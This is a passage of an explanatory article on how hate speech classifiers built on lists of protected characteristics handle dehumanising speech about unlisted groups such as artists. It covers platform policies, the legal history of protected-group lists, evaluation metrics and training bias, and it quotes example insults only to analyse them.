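# Do hate speech classifiers built on lists of protected groups detect dehumanising speech about other groups?

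## How a list of protected characteristics becomes an automated decision

A hate speech classifier is a program that reads a post and estimates whether it breaks a rule against hate. Social media platforms use classifiers because their users write far more than human moderators can read. Most of these rules are based on a list of protected characteristics, which are attributes such as race, religion or sex for which a law or policy forbids attacking people. Turning that list into a decision about a particular post takes several steps, some done by people and some by software.

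"Muslims are parasites" and "Artists are parasites" make the same insult with the same grammar, but systems built on lists of protected groups treat them differently. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, labels a longer version of the second sentence non-hateful because it defines hate as abuse of protected groups, and artists are not such a group. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also separates the two. Meta removes comparisons of people to animals, pathogens and other "sub-human life forms" when the attack is based on a protected characteristic. Its list includes religion but not occupation, which gets some protection only when a post mentions it along with a listed characteristic. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers would put the two sentences in different categories,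 because it counts hateful content about non-protected groups, such as chess players, as harassment.

Under these policies, Muslims are a listed target and artists are an unlisted one. Whether a group is listed depends on the policy. For example, *HATECHECK* leaves poverty off its list, but *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), a collection of definitions, includes one that gives "all poor people are stupid" as its example of hate speech.

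Both parasite sentences are dehumanising speech because they present people as less than human, as other posts do by comparing people to vermin, disease or filth. Neither sentence calls for action. Incitement is speech that urges an audience to violence, hostility or discrimination against people, or is likely to lead it there. "Death to all capitalists", another of the *HATECHECK* sentences, incites without comparing capitalists to anything. According to *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), international law requires speech to promote violence before it counts as hateful, but researchers who build classifiers usually do not. Escalation is a rise over time in the hostility of speech about a target or within a conversation, so no single post can show it.

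### From policy to action

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes how platforms have traditionally turned rules into automated decisions. Policy writers set out what the platform forbids. Staff turn the policy into a guide for annotators, the people who label example posts. Engineers train a model on the labelled posts and choose the model score at which the platform will act.

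The list of protected characteristics starts in the written policy, where it takes up very little room. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 26,298 words in Meta's moderation policies and 3,014 in those of the smaller network Bluesky. Meta's definition of hateful conduct lists the protected characteristics in sixteen words.

Annotation guides often turn the list into an explicit exclusion rule. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of models for hate speech moderation, reproduces one dataset's rule that abuse without a protected-group target is not hate. Under a similar rule in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, a comment must appeal, openly or by implication, to at least one protected characteristic, so an insult alone is not enough. An annotator following such a rule has to mark "Artists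 are parasites" as not hate, regardless of her own view.

Anyone could look up the list in the guide and dispute it, but they can't read it from her label. In a dataset with only two labels, hate and not hate, the artists sentence gets the same zero as "Artists need better studios", with no record of why. Labels like these also take a lot of time and work to produce. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe how policy makers at Meta label a few hundred posts to fix the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week.

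Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as it can. The trained model doesn't contain the list as text, but its decisions may still follow it. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, tested this for six well-known datasets. They sorted each dataset's definition into what it includes, excludes and leaves unmentioned, trained models on the data, and compared the models' decisions with the definition. They found mismatches in both directions. One definition excludes dominant groups such as white people, but models trained on that dataset flagged attacks on white people as hate. Another covers men, but models trained on that dataset often failed to flag attacks on men. Its annotators had marked one post that called men trash as hate and two similar posts as not hate.

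A newer method doesn't need a labelled dataset. The platform gives a large language model, the kind of general-purpose text model behind chatbots, a policy prompt containing the written rule, and the model applies that rule to each post. The list of protected characteristics is part of the prompt, so a moderator can change it by editing a sentence. Palla and colleagues warn that the output may also change for worse reasons, such as a switch from paragraphs to bullet points in the prompt. The two methods can be combined. Liu and colleagues put the policy in the prompt and also train the model on labelled posts, so the list affects decisions through both the prompt and the training labels.

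Either way, the model usually outputs a score, which Liu and colleagues write as P, the probability that a post violates the policy. The system flags the post if P ≥ τ. The threshold τ (tau) is a cutoff between 0 and 1 that engineers set on a sample of labelled posts to reach the error rates they want. No group appears in the formula, so the list affects the score and the threshold only through what went into the model earlier.

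Classifying a post and deciding what to do with it are separate steps. Meta's *how enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a second system that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. OpenAI likewise advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. The list of protected characteristics can also affect this second step. A website that blocks posts with a high hate score but only logs those with a high harassment score will remove the sentence about Muslims and leave up the one about artists, even if the classifier flagged both as abuse.

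### Two ways to miss an unlisted target

So when "Artists are parasites" stays online, there are two possible explanations, and they have little to do with each other.

One kind of miss is exclusion by definition. The system classifies the sentence as abuse but not as hate, because the target is unlisted. The policy has worked as written, so this is a miss only by a standard wider than the system's own rules. A platform may have good reason to prefer the narrow rule, because people say harsh things about bankers, landlords and politicians, and banning all of it would remove a good deal of ordinary political speech.

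The other is failure to transfer, in which the model does not recognise the abuse because the target is unlike the groups in its training data. This is unintended and can happen even when the policy covers the target group.

*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that first marks the target of a post and any mention of a protected characteristic, threat or dehumanising comparison. A fixed rule then derives the verdict from these marks. For "Artists are parasites", the correct marks are a target ("Artists") and a dehumanising comparison ("are parasites"), with no protected characteristic, so the rule returns "not hateful". The marks make it possible to distinguish this exclusion by definition from a failure to transfer, in which the mark on "are parasites" would already be missing before the rule is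 applied.

Calabrese and colleagues point out that, in real posts, comparisons to parasites are used about some groups, such as immigrants, more than others. A model may therefore learn to mark the phrase as dehumanising only when it is used about those groups, and miss it when it is used about others. In one of their experiments, a model trained on real posts marked "should be shot" as a threat when the targets were lesbians but missed the same words when the targets were Indigenous Australians. The first post gave the writer's own opinion while the second reported other people's, so the target may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, Indigenous Australians are a listed target under any policy that names race, so listing a group does not guarantee that a model will recognise abuse of it.

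When a policy's definition excludes a group, whoever controls the policy has to change the rule and carry the change through every later step. On the traditional route, the change makes old labels wrong, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling is often impractical. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a lighter procedure for a system that decides new posts by comparing them with a library of past cases. After a policy change, software retrieves the cases that the change might affect, and moderators correct their labels. With a prompted model, the edit itself takes a minute. Collecting more data under the old guide will not help, because another thousand dehumanising posts about artists, each labelled zero, would only reinforce the exclusion.

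Changing the policy does not by itself fix a classifier's failure to transfer. If a platform adds artists to its policy, a classifier already trained on labels will behave the same way, because its weights have not changed. It needs examples of abuse aimed at a wider range of targets, or a training method that separates the insult from the group. Liu and colleagues estimate that going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much in human labelling.

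It therefore matters which of the two has happened, and this is easier to find out with some systems than others. Where a service gives separate scores, a high harassment score with a low hate score suggests that it detected the abuse but classified it as harassment, while low scores on both suggest that it did not detect the abuse. A classifier with a single hate score does not allow this comparison. If its training data included many attacks on unlisted targets, all labelled zero, it may have learned to give such attacks low scores, and the effect of the exclusion would then look from outside like a failure to transfer.

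### What the usual measures count

The standard measures of a classifier do not separate the two either, and an example with invented counts shows why. A platform whose policy lists religion but not occupation runs its classifier on 1,000 posts, with the threshold at 0.5.

| Type of post | Posts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising, listed target | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Dehumanising, unlisted target | 50 | 5 | 45 |
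| No abuse | 850 | 15 | 835 |

Under the policy only the 100 posts about listed targets are violations. The classifier caught 80 of them, so its recall, the share of violations caught, is 0.80, and its false-negative rate, the share missed, is 20%. It flagged 100 posts in all and was right about 80, which makes its precision, the share of flags that are right, 0.80 as well. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

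F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is also 0.80 here. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower one, so a classifier needs to do well on both to get a high score. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. Under this policy, the 50 posts that dehumanise unlisted targets count as harmless, so the rate is 20 out of 900, or about 2.2%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the labels, is 96%.

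Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the classifier flags 60 of the violations and 5 other posts at a threshold of 0.8, precision rises to 0.92 and recall drops to 0.60.

If we also count the table's 50 posts about unlisted targets as violations, the classifier's decisions stay the same, but recall falls from 0.80 to 0.57, F1 falls to 0.68, the false-negative rate more than doubles to 43%, and accuracy falls from 96% to 92%. The first count treated the 45 of these posts that the classifier left unflagged as successes and the 5 it flagged as errors. Accuracy in that count would have been 96% whether the classifier recognised all 45 as abuse and let them pass because of the list, or could not recognise the dehumanisation of artists at all.

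Accuracy is also a weak measure when violations are rare, as they are on real platforms. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts unsafe in any way, from pornography to threats. A program that flagged nothing would have been about 97.3% accurate on that sample. Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22 on the random posts. It flagged no safe posts but missed most of the unsafe ones.

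In real tests too, models can be marked wrong for detecting abuse of unlisted targets. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on the *HATECHECK* sentences. All four exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences. Of the 26 sentences that every model got wrong, 24 were abuse of individuals or of non-protected targets, which the models classed as hateful but the labels class as non-hateful.

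A single score can also hide a classifier's failure to transfer to new groups, because developers usually test it on posts held back from the collection they trained it on, so the same groups appear in both. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) reviewed studies that tested models on other collections and found that F1 scores fell by 30 points or more in some cases. Not all of that drop comes from unfamiliar targets, since the collections also differ in vocabulary and in how they define hate.

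Separating the two kinds of miss requires labelling every post for whether it dehumanises anyone and whether the policy lists the target, then calculating recall separately for listed and unlisted targets. In the invented example, recall is 0.80 for listed targets and 0.10 for unlisted ones.

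## Which groups the lists cover and what happens to speech about the rest

Any comparison of recall for listed and unlisted targets depends on which list is used, and the lists in use differ. Platforms took much of theirs from law. YouTube based its protected groups on existing laws and on advice from experts in fields such as civil rights. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing that reproduces the company's rules, traces the company's list to international human rights standards. But there is no settled legal answer to who belongs on such a list or whether it should be complete.

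### Closed and open lists in law

A closed list covers only the characteristics it names. Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of "national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Its list omits sex, disability, politics and occupation. The European Union's Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA, which requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred, covers groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. Under its preamble, states may extend the related offences of condoning or denying atrocities to other groups, such as those defined by social status or political convictions.

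The best-known closed list of protected groups, in the Genocide Convention, covers national, ethnical, racial and religious groups but not political ones. The UN General Assembly's 1946 resolution declaring genocide a crime had named "racial, religious, political and other groups" among the victims. Delegates drafting the Convention argued over political groups and voted them out in late 1948. Opponents held that people join and leave parties too freely for a party to be a stable group. Some supporters of including political groups gave way because they feared that governments fighting rebels at home would refuse to ratify. The Convention's ban on inciting genocide therefore covers only incitement to destroy one of the four listed kinds of group.

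An open list ends with a phrase that covers groups the list does not name. The UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech (2019) defines hate speech as attacks or pejorative language about people because of who they are, and lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender "or other identity factor". The Strategy guides UN bodies and creates no criminal offences, but criminal law can also use open lists. Section 130 of the German criminal code covers incitement against national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and also against "sections of the population", a phrase wide enough to include groups defined by occupation or politics.

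One main argument for closed lists is legal certainty. People need to know beforehand what they can go to prison for, and judges should not have to decide afterwards whether landlords or hunters share an identity factor. Governments can also use open wording against their critics. Russia's incitement law covers hatred of any "social group", and in 2008 a Russian court convicted the blogger Savva Terentyev of inciting hatred against the police as a social group, because he had written that bad police officers should burn in ovens on town squares. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, partly because the police could hardly count as a minority with a history of oppression. The other main argument for closed lists is past persecution. The lists cover people who have been persecuted and may well be persecuted again, and they leave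 everyone free to insult the powerful.

A list drawn up after one atrocity describes the victims of that atrocity, but the next campaign may target a different group. Lenin called the kulaks, the better-off peasants, spiders and leeches in 1918, and in 1930 and 1931 the Soviet state deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks. In Cambodia, Pol Pot warned in 1976 of "microbes" inside the ruling party, and the regime's security police tortured and killed thousands of party members as hidden enemies. In 2018 a UN-backed tribunal convicted two of the regime's leaders of genocide, but only for the killing of ethnic Vietnamese and Cham Muslims. Its convictions over the party purges were for crimes against humanity, a charge that does not require victims to belong to one of the Genocide Convention's four groups.

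In a more recent case, in the age of social media, President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines asked in a speech soon after taking office in 2016 whether drug users were human. In 2017 his justice secretary, Vitaliano Aguirre, said that drug suspects were "not humanity". By the government's own count, police killed more than 6,000 people in anti-drug operations, and human rights groups put the full toll far higher. In March 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested Duterte on a warrant from the International Criminal Court, again for crimes against humanity.

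It is hard to say how much the speech contributed to the violence in any of these cases. But neither Article 20(2) nor the Genocide Convention lists kulaks, party members or drug users, so the history of persecution is weaker support for the short lists than it first seems.

### The lists at Meta, YouTube and TikTok

The three companies' lists are longer than those in the treaties. The table draws on Meta's current policy, YouTube's *Hate speech policy* and the guidelines in TikTok's filing.

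| Platform | Listed outright | Listed on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity, serious disease | Age and occupation, if a post also mentions a listed characteristic; refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers, against the most severe attacks |
| YouTube | Age, caste, ethnicity, race, disability, immigration status, nationality, religion, sex, gender, sexual orientation, veteran status, victims of a major violent event and their kin | None |
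| TikTok | Caste, disability, ethnicity, gender, gender identity, immigration status, national origin, race, religion, serious disease, sex, sexual orientation, tribe | Age; other attributes, if for instance a local organisation supplies the context |

New TikTok guidelines took effect in September 2026, after the filing. ConductAtlas' *TikTok Community Guidelines*, which was generated automatically by a tracker, records substantive changes only to the rules on regulated goods.

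YouTube's list of protected groups includes veterans, but Facebook's does not. No company in the table protects occupation, political opinion, poverty or drug use in its own right. None of the three policies mentions addiction, though a drug user might argue that it is a serious disease or a disability.

Meta divides hateful conduct into two tiers and protects migrants only from the more severe one, which includes dehumanising comparisons and allegations of violent crime. Its rules therefore prohibit calling immigrants cockroaches but allow calling them stupid, because insults belong to the second tier, which applies only to the listed characteristics. YouTube includes immigration status on its main list, so it also treats claims that immigrants are less intelligent as hate speech.

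Mentioning an occupation once removed a group's protection at Facebook. In 2017 Julia Angwin and Hannes Grassegger of the news organisation ProPublica published internal slides that the company had used to train its moderators. Under the rule on the slides, a group defined by two protected characteristics was protected, but a group defined by a protected characteristic and an unprotected one was not. A quiz slide had moderators choose which of three groups Facebook protected, female drivers, Black children or white men. The answer was white men, because race and sex were protected characteristics, while driving and age were not. By the same logic Facebook left up a US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims, because the adjective limited it to a subset of a religious group.

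Meta's current policy gives such combinations some protection, but two exceptions keep part of the old logic. The policy does not protect a group that a post describes as having carried out violent or sexual crimes, or a group that makes up less than half of a protected group.

In January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct" and rewrote much of it. The marked-up text on Meta's policy page shows that the company kept the ten listed characteristics but changed what people may say about the groups. It removed comparisons to filth, faeces and diseases such as cancer from the most severe tier, along with references to women as household objects and to transgender people as "it". Comparisons to insects, animals and microbes stayed in that tier. The new text also permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

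For listed groups, some of the deleted material is still prohibited as an insult, because the second tier covers allegations of dirtiness. That tier does not protect migrants. Going by the rules' wording alone, "immigrants are filth" went from forbidden to allowed, although it presents people as less than human just as clearly as before. The January rewrite narrowed the gap between listed and unlisted targets by reducing protection for the listed ones.

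The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has since taken up several disputes about migrants. In its *Multiple Case Decision*, a majority of the Board found that two posts about immigration, one Polish and one German, broke the renamed policy, although Meta had found no violation in either. The majority objected to the Polish post because it used a slur for Black people, and so attacked a listed target. In September 2026, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board ordered the removal of a fake video of a British local politician that Meta had left up, because it contained hate speech against refugees. The same month, the Board took on a case about a post on African immigrants filling labour shortages, announced in *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026).

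According to the Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, Meta has also added language models to recheck enforcement decisions, mainly for posts that an existing system has already flagged for removal. This can prevent wrongful removals, but it does little to catch unflagged posts, which include most abuse of unlisted targets.

Other companies edit their lists as well. Tubefilter (2025), in *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules has trans rights advocates concerned*, reported that YouTube had deleted "gender identity and expression" from its policy without announcing it. The policy still lists gender, so it is unclear whether it covers transgender people.

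### How far a company's own rules can differ

TikTok lists thirteen protected attributes under a general test, which covers characteristics that people are born with, that are immutable, or that would cause severe psychological harm if someone had to change them or was attacked because of them. The last criterion could cover many more attributes than the thirteen listed. Someone who lives in poverty, or who has spent thirty years as a nurse, might well suffer severe harm from being attacked for it.

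TikTok's rules are also unclear about whether dehumanising speech must target a protected group to be forbidden. Most items on its list of forbidden hate speech specify a "protected group" or "protected attributes", but the item on dehumanisation forbids "dehumanizing people, including by comparing them to animals or objects". Read literally, this item covers unprotected groups such as artists. But the policy's introduction describes hate speech as attacks based on protected attributes, so moderators may well apply that limit to dehumanisation too. A language model with the same text in its prompt could apply the limit or ignore it.

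TikTok's list of protected characteristics is longer for advertisements than for ordinary videos. Its advertising policy of June 2026, *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying*, adds political or union affiliation, socio-economic background, family status and veteran status, among others, and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An advertisement that compares trade unionists to vermin breaks this policy because union affiliation is on the list, but an ordinary video that makes the same comparison breaks a rule only if the unqualified sentence on dehumanisation applies. Meta uses the same ten characteristics for advertisements as for posts.

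Google, which owns YouTube, has an open list in its rules for publishers. *Dangerous or derogatory content* names about nine characteristics and adds any other that is "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization". Homeless people would have a strong claim to protection under that wording, and bankers a weak one. The rule falls between the closed lists and the wording "other identity factor", because it admits new groups but sets a condition for admitting them. Moderators still have to judge what counts as systemic, and they may disagree.

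A platform can use a longer list of protected groups for advertising, because companies review ads before they run and people don't expect to argue about politics there as much as they do elsewhere. The differences between lists suggest that a platform's list reflects what the company wants to allow in a given place as much as any settled view of who can be dehumanised.

Some platform rules still cover speech about unlisted groups. Bans on threats and calls for violence usually cover any target, and platforms also prohibit harassment. According to an older TikTok page on hate, attacks that don't focus on the characteristics of "an individual or group" may count as bullying or harassment. But harassment rules mostly protect individuals. YouTube's harassment policy protects people whom viewers can identify, while its hate policy protects listed groups. "Artists are parasites" names nobody and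 attacks no listed group, so neither policy covers it. A video that repeatedly called one named artist a parasite might break the harassment policy.

### How classifier taxonomies sort the remainder

A moderation model has to classify speech about unlisted groups somehow, even if only as "safe". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) describes a model that scores content separately in thirteen categories. The hate category covers race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. The harassment category covers harassing language "towards any target", including hateful content about non-protected groups such as chess players, which the hate category excludes. Both categories have a threatening version for content that also includes violence or serious harm. A threat to kill all chess players therefore belongs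 under harassment/threatening, and the same threat against Hindus belongs under hate/threatening.

Llama Guard is a family of models from Meta that check the prompts and replies of chatbots. Llama Guard 3 (2024) defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people on the basis of "sensitive, personal characteristics" such as race or religion. Meta aligned its categories with those of MLCommons, an industry consortium, whose AILuminate benchmark (2024) for chatbot safety defines hate in much the same terms. Neither taxonomy has a general harassment category that could cover abuse of other groups. Both cover defamation, defined as false claims about a real person, and violent crime, but "Artists are parasites" neither makes such a claim nor encourages such a crime. Under these definitions, the correct label for the sentence is "safe", so a developer who uses the standard categories gets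 no record that it was abusive.

The phrase "sensitive, personal characteristics" is less definite than a list, so a model might extend it to poverty or addiction, but extending it to being an artist would be harder to justify.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that can both understand and generate text and images, takes a third approach. For tasks that produce images, it divides a single Hate category into two parts. H1, harassment and insults, covers abuse, humiliation and "degrading commentary" about individuals or non-protected groups. H2 covers slurs, dehumanisation, stereotypes and incitement against protected groups, with race, religion, gender and disability as examples. An image of artists as parasites would count as Hate under this scheme but not under OpenAI's.

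Even so, Lee and colleagues mention dehumanisation only in their definition of H2. They built the benchmark by collecting twenty short "unsafe triggers" for each subcategory, the smallest elements that make a request break the rules, and expanding them into full test scenarios. Someone writing triggers from the two definitions would naturally put vermin and disease under H2 and name-calling under H1. If that happened, a model could score well on both parts without being tested on a request to dehumanise an unlisted group.

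The category names can mislead anyone who compares models. The Hate category in *UniSAFE* includes insults to a single person. The one in OpenAI's model excludes abuse of chess players, as does the one in Llama Guard, which does not record that abuse under any other category. Because of these definitions, two models can label the same post differently even when both detect the same abuse.

### What a platform loses by acting only on hate

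Suppose a platform uses OpenAI's model and removes posts with a high hate score, but takes no action on harassment. Let s be the share of dehumanising posts on the platform that have listed targets, and r the hate score's recall on those posts. If the model follows its definitions and gives unlisted targets a low hate score, the share of all dehumanising posts that the platform removes is

overall recall = s × r

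In the previous section's invented example, 100 of the 150 dehumanising posts had listed targets, so s is 0.67. With r at 0.80, the platform removes 53% of the dehumanising posts. A perfect classifier, with an r of 1, would remove 67%, which is the most that further training on the same definition could achieve. During a strike or an election, when more of the abuse is about occupations and parties, s might fall to 0.2, and a perfect classifier would then remove 20% of the dehumanising posts.

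Improving the classifier would also stop it from flagging the example's 5 posts about unlisted targets. Lowering the threshold would flag some of them again, along with many harmless posts, because the hate score was not designed to rank abuse of unlisted groups.

A platform can catch the posts about chess players by acting on the harassment score as well. OpenAI suggests that developers start with the model's overall "flagged" field, a yes-or-no output for potentially harmful content of any kind, and then look at the separate categories. The harassment category also contains personal insults and quarrels between users, so a platform that wants to remove dehumanising speech about any group but leave ordinary rudeness alone can't rely on a threshold on that score. It also needs to check how each post describes its target.

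Detecting dehumanising images requires other tools, because both categories accept only text. An image sent without text gets a score of 0 on each, no matter which group it depicts as rats.

OpenAI reports its model's performance on each category, and the figures for threats at first seem to show weaker protection for unlisted groups.

| Category | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
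| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Harassment/threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.711 |

A classifier has one precision value and one recall value at each threshold. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces a curve, and the area under it, between 0 and 1, summarises performance across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of violations in the test set at every threshold, so its area is roughly that share, or 0.10 if a tenth of the posts are violations and 0.01 if a hundredth are.

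The same dependence affects good classifiers. If 1,000 out of 10,000 posts are threats, a classifier that catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 2% of other posts makes 800 correct flags and 180 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.82. If only 100 are threats, it makes 80 correct flags and 198 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 0.29. Its ability to recognise a threat is the same in both tests, but its precision-recall curve is much lower in the second.

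The gap between 0.637 and 0.711 could mean that the model is worse at recognising threats outside the hate category, or that such threats were rarer in the test data. OpenAI doesn't report how common each category was alongside the scores. Among the broader categories, however, harassment scores higher than hate. Rarity probably explains part of the drop from harassment to harassment/threatening, because threats are a subset of harassment and so can't be more common.

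The harassment categories also cover any target, including named individuals, so neither score measures abuse of unlisted groups alone. The tests date from September 2024. A direct comparison would use the same threats, in equal numbers, against listed and unlisted groups, and would count a threat against an unlisted group, such as chess players, as caught if any category flagged it.

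## What training on listed groups teaches a model about other groups

A classifier trained on attacks on listed groups may learn to recognise dehumanising language in general, or only attacks on those groups. Finding out which requires testing it on a group missing from its training data. Researchers who have run such tests report results ranging from almost no loss in performance to models that miss nearly all of the abuse. The way a group's name affects a classifier's score explains part of this variation.

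### How group names get into the score

When most of the training posts that mention a group are hateful, a classifier learns to use the group's name to predict that a post is hateful. Dixon, Li and colleagues showed in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) that imbalances in training data can bias a classifier in this way, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that annotators had labelled for toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) gives "gay" and "muslim" as examples of names that toxicity models wrongly learned to associate with toxicity because people attack those groups so often.

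In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI report the same shortcut in their moderation model, which could classify the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate. The phrase occurred in 21 training examples, all from *HATECHECK*, and 17 of them were hateful. An earlier version of the model also gave "black women" a high hate score.

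These are false positives, harmless words that a classifier flags because they name a group. The same shortcut can produce false negatives for groups that aren't on the list. In an invented example, a model starts every sentence with a score of −4, adds a weight for the group word and a weight for the insult, and turns the sum z into a probability with the logistic function, P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight is 3 for "Muslims", 2.5 for "parasites" and 0 for every other word.

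| Sentence | Sum (z) | Score (P) |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims are parasites | −4 + 3 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Muslims are fasting | −4 + 3 = −1 | 0.27 |
| Artists are parasites | −4 + 2.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Tapeworms are parasites | −4 + 2.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies both sentences about Muslims correctly but misses the dehumanising one about artists. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that sentence would also flag the harmless one about fasting, which scores higher, and the model would still have no way to distinguish artists from tapeworms.

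Ordinary training can produce weights like these. Whenever the model scores a hateful post too low, training raises the weight of every word in it, so "Muslims are parasites" raises the weights of "Muslims" and "parasites". Harmless posts about Muslims then lower the weight of "Muslims", as posts about biology do for "parasites". The weight of "artists" stays at 0 if the data contain no posts about artists, and falls below 0 if they contain attacks on artists that annotators labelled as not hate. If that weight were −1, "Artists are parasites" would score 0.08.

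Current classifiers represent each word as a long list of numbers instead of giving it a fixed weight. The numbers depend on the surrounding words and reflect how people used the word in a very large amount of other text. "Artists" may well be closer to "immigrants" than to "tapeworms" in this representation, so some of what the model learned about one group can carry over to another, though how much has to be measured.

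### OpenAI's templates

Markov and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut with sentences built from templates such as "X is selfish" and "X is narrow-minded". They labelled a sentence hateful if X was a real demographic group, such as Latinos, and safe if X was a random object, such as a black blanket. A model can't get both right by reacting to the group's name alone or to the insult alone, so it has to learn to consider them together.

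The method improved detection of hateful content in text from OpenAI's own services. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 on this text, and adding 69,000 of the synthetic examples raised it to 0.551.

But these templates, as Markov and colleagues describe them, contrast demographic groups with objects, and accountants are neither. A model could fit such data equally well by learning that an insult is hateful when its subject is any group of people, or only when its subject is one of the groups in the templates. A model that learned the second rule would treat "accountants are selfish" like the sentence about the blanket, and the templates would have taught it to ignore abuse of unlisted groups. This is an inference from the design of the templates, not a measured result. Anyone with access to the model could easily test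 it by putting accountants, tenants and drug users into the same sentences and comparing the scores with those for Latinos and for blankets.

If OpenAI trained on all of *HATECHECK*, its non-hateful labels for abuse of non-protected groups may have pushed the model the same way.

Real posts improved the model much more than templates did. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's services raised the area for hateful content from 0.551 to 0.843. Hateful content made up only 0.17% of a random sample of that text, so labelling only random posts would have been wasteful. The engineers therefore combined some random posts with posts that the current model scored either high or close to 0.5. In an experiment comparing this selection with random sampling, it raised the share of hateful content among the labelled posts to 3.09%.

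Selecting posts this way can keep a model from learning to recognise attacks it already misses. If the model gives "Artists are parasites" a hate score of 0.18, the score is neither high nor close to 0.5, so annotators will see the post only if it is in the random part of the sample or is selected for its score in another category. A company that later added artists to its policy would find few attacks on artists in its labelled data, even if its users had written many.

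### What theory can guarantee

In machine learning theory, training on one collection of data and using the model on another is called domain adaptation. Here the old collection is posts about the groups in the training data, and the new one is posts about a group that was missing. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives an upper limit on the error in such a case, drawing on work by Ben-David and colleagues from 2006 and 2010. With the labels "old" and "new" for the two collections, it is

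R_new(ĥ) ≤ min R_new(h) + 2C√(V/n) + 2E|f_old − f_new| + 2d(P_old, P_new)

On the left is the error rate, on posts about the new group, of a model ĥ trained only on old posts. The limit holds with high probability and is the sum of four terms:

- min R_new(h) is the lowest error that any model of the same type could reach on the new posts.
- 2C√(V/n) is the cost of learning from a limited sample. It grows with V, a measure of how flexible the model is, and shrinks as the number of training posts n grows. C is a constant.
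- 2E|f_old − f_new| measures disagreement about labels. For any post, f is the probability that it gets the label "hateful" under the old or the new rules, and E averages the difference over the old posts.
- 2d(P_old, P_new) measures how different the posts themselves are. The distance d is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two collections assign to any one set of posts. It is 0 if the collections are alike and 1 if they have nothing in common.

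The last two terms correspond closely to the two kinds of miss, exclusion by definition and failure to transfer. If annotators labelled attacks on artists as not hate and the platform now wants to catch them, f_old and f_new assign different labels to those posts, which is exclusion by definition. Training on more posts labelled under the old rules won't reduce this difference, because n appears only in the second term. Failure to transfer corresponds to the fourth term, the distance between the posts.

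The limit is useless for a completely new target. If every new post mentions artists and no old post does, then d is 1 and the last term is 2. An error rate can't be higher than 1, so the limit allows anything from perfect transfer to total failure. A good score on the old groups therefore guarantees nothing about artists, though the limit doesn't predict that a model will fail on them.

The inequality suggests a repair, which is to remove information about which group a post describes while keeping the fact that it describes people. Deleting the group's name from each post before classifying it would not be enough. "Muslims are parasites" and "Artists are parasites" would become the same sentence, which would shrink the distance, but "Tapeworms are parasites" would become that sentence too. No model could then label all three correctly, so the first term would rise.

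### Leaving a group out of training

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, found that models performed much worse on groups missing from the training data. They took four datasets in which annotators had recorded the target of each hateful post and assembled ten collections, each with hate against one group: women, Black people, Muslims and Arabs, LGBTQ+ people, Asian people, Latinx people, Jews, white people, men or Christians. Every collection drew equally on the four datasets, so differences between datasets could not easily be mistaken for differences between groups. They then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on each collection and tested it on all ten.

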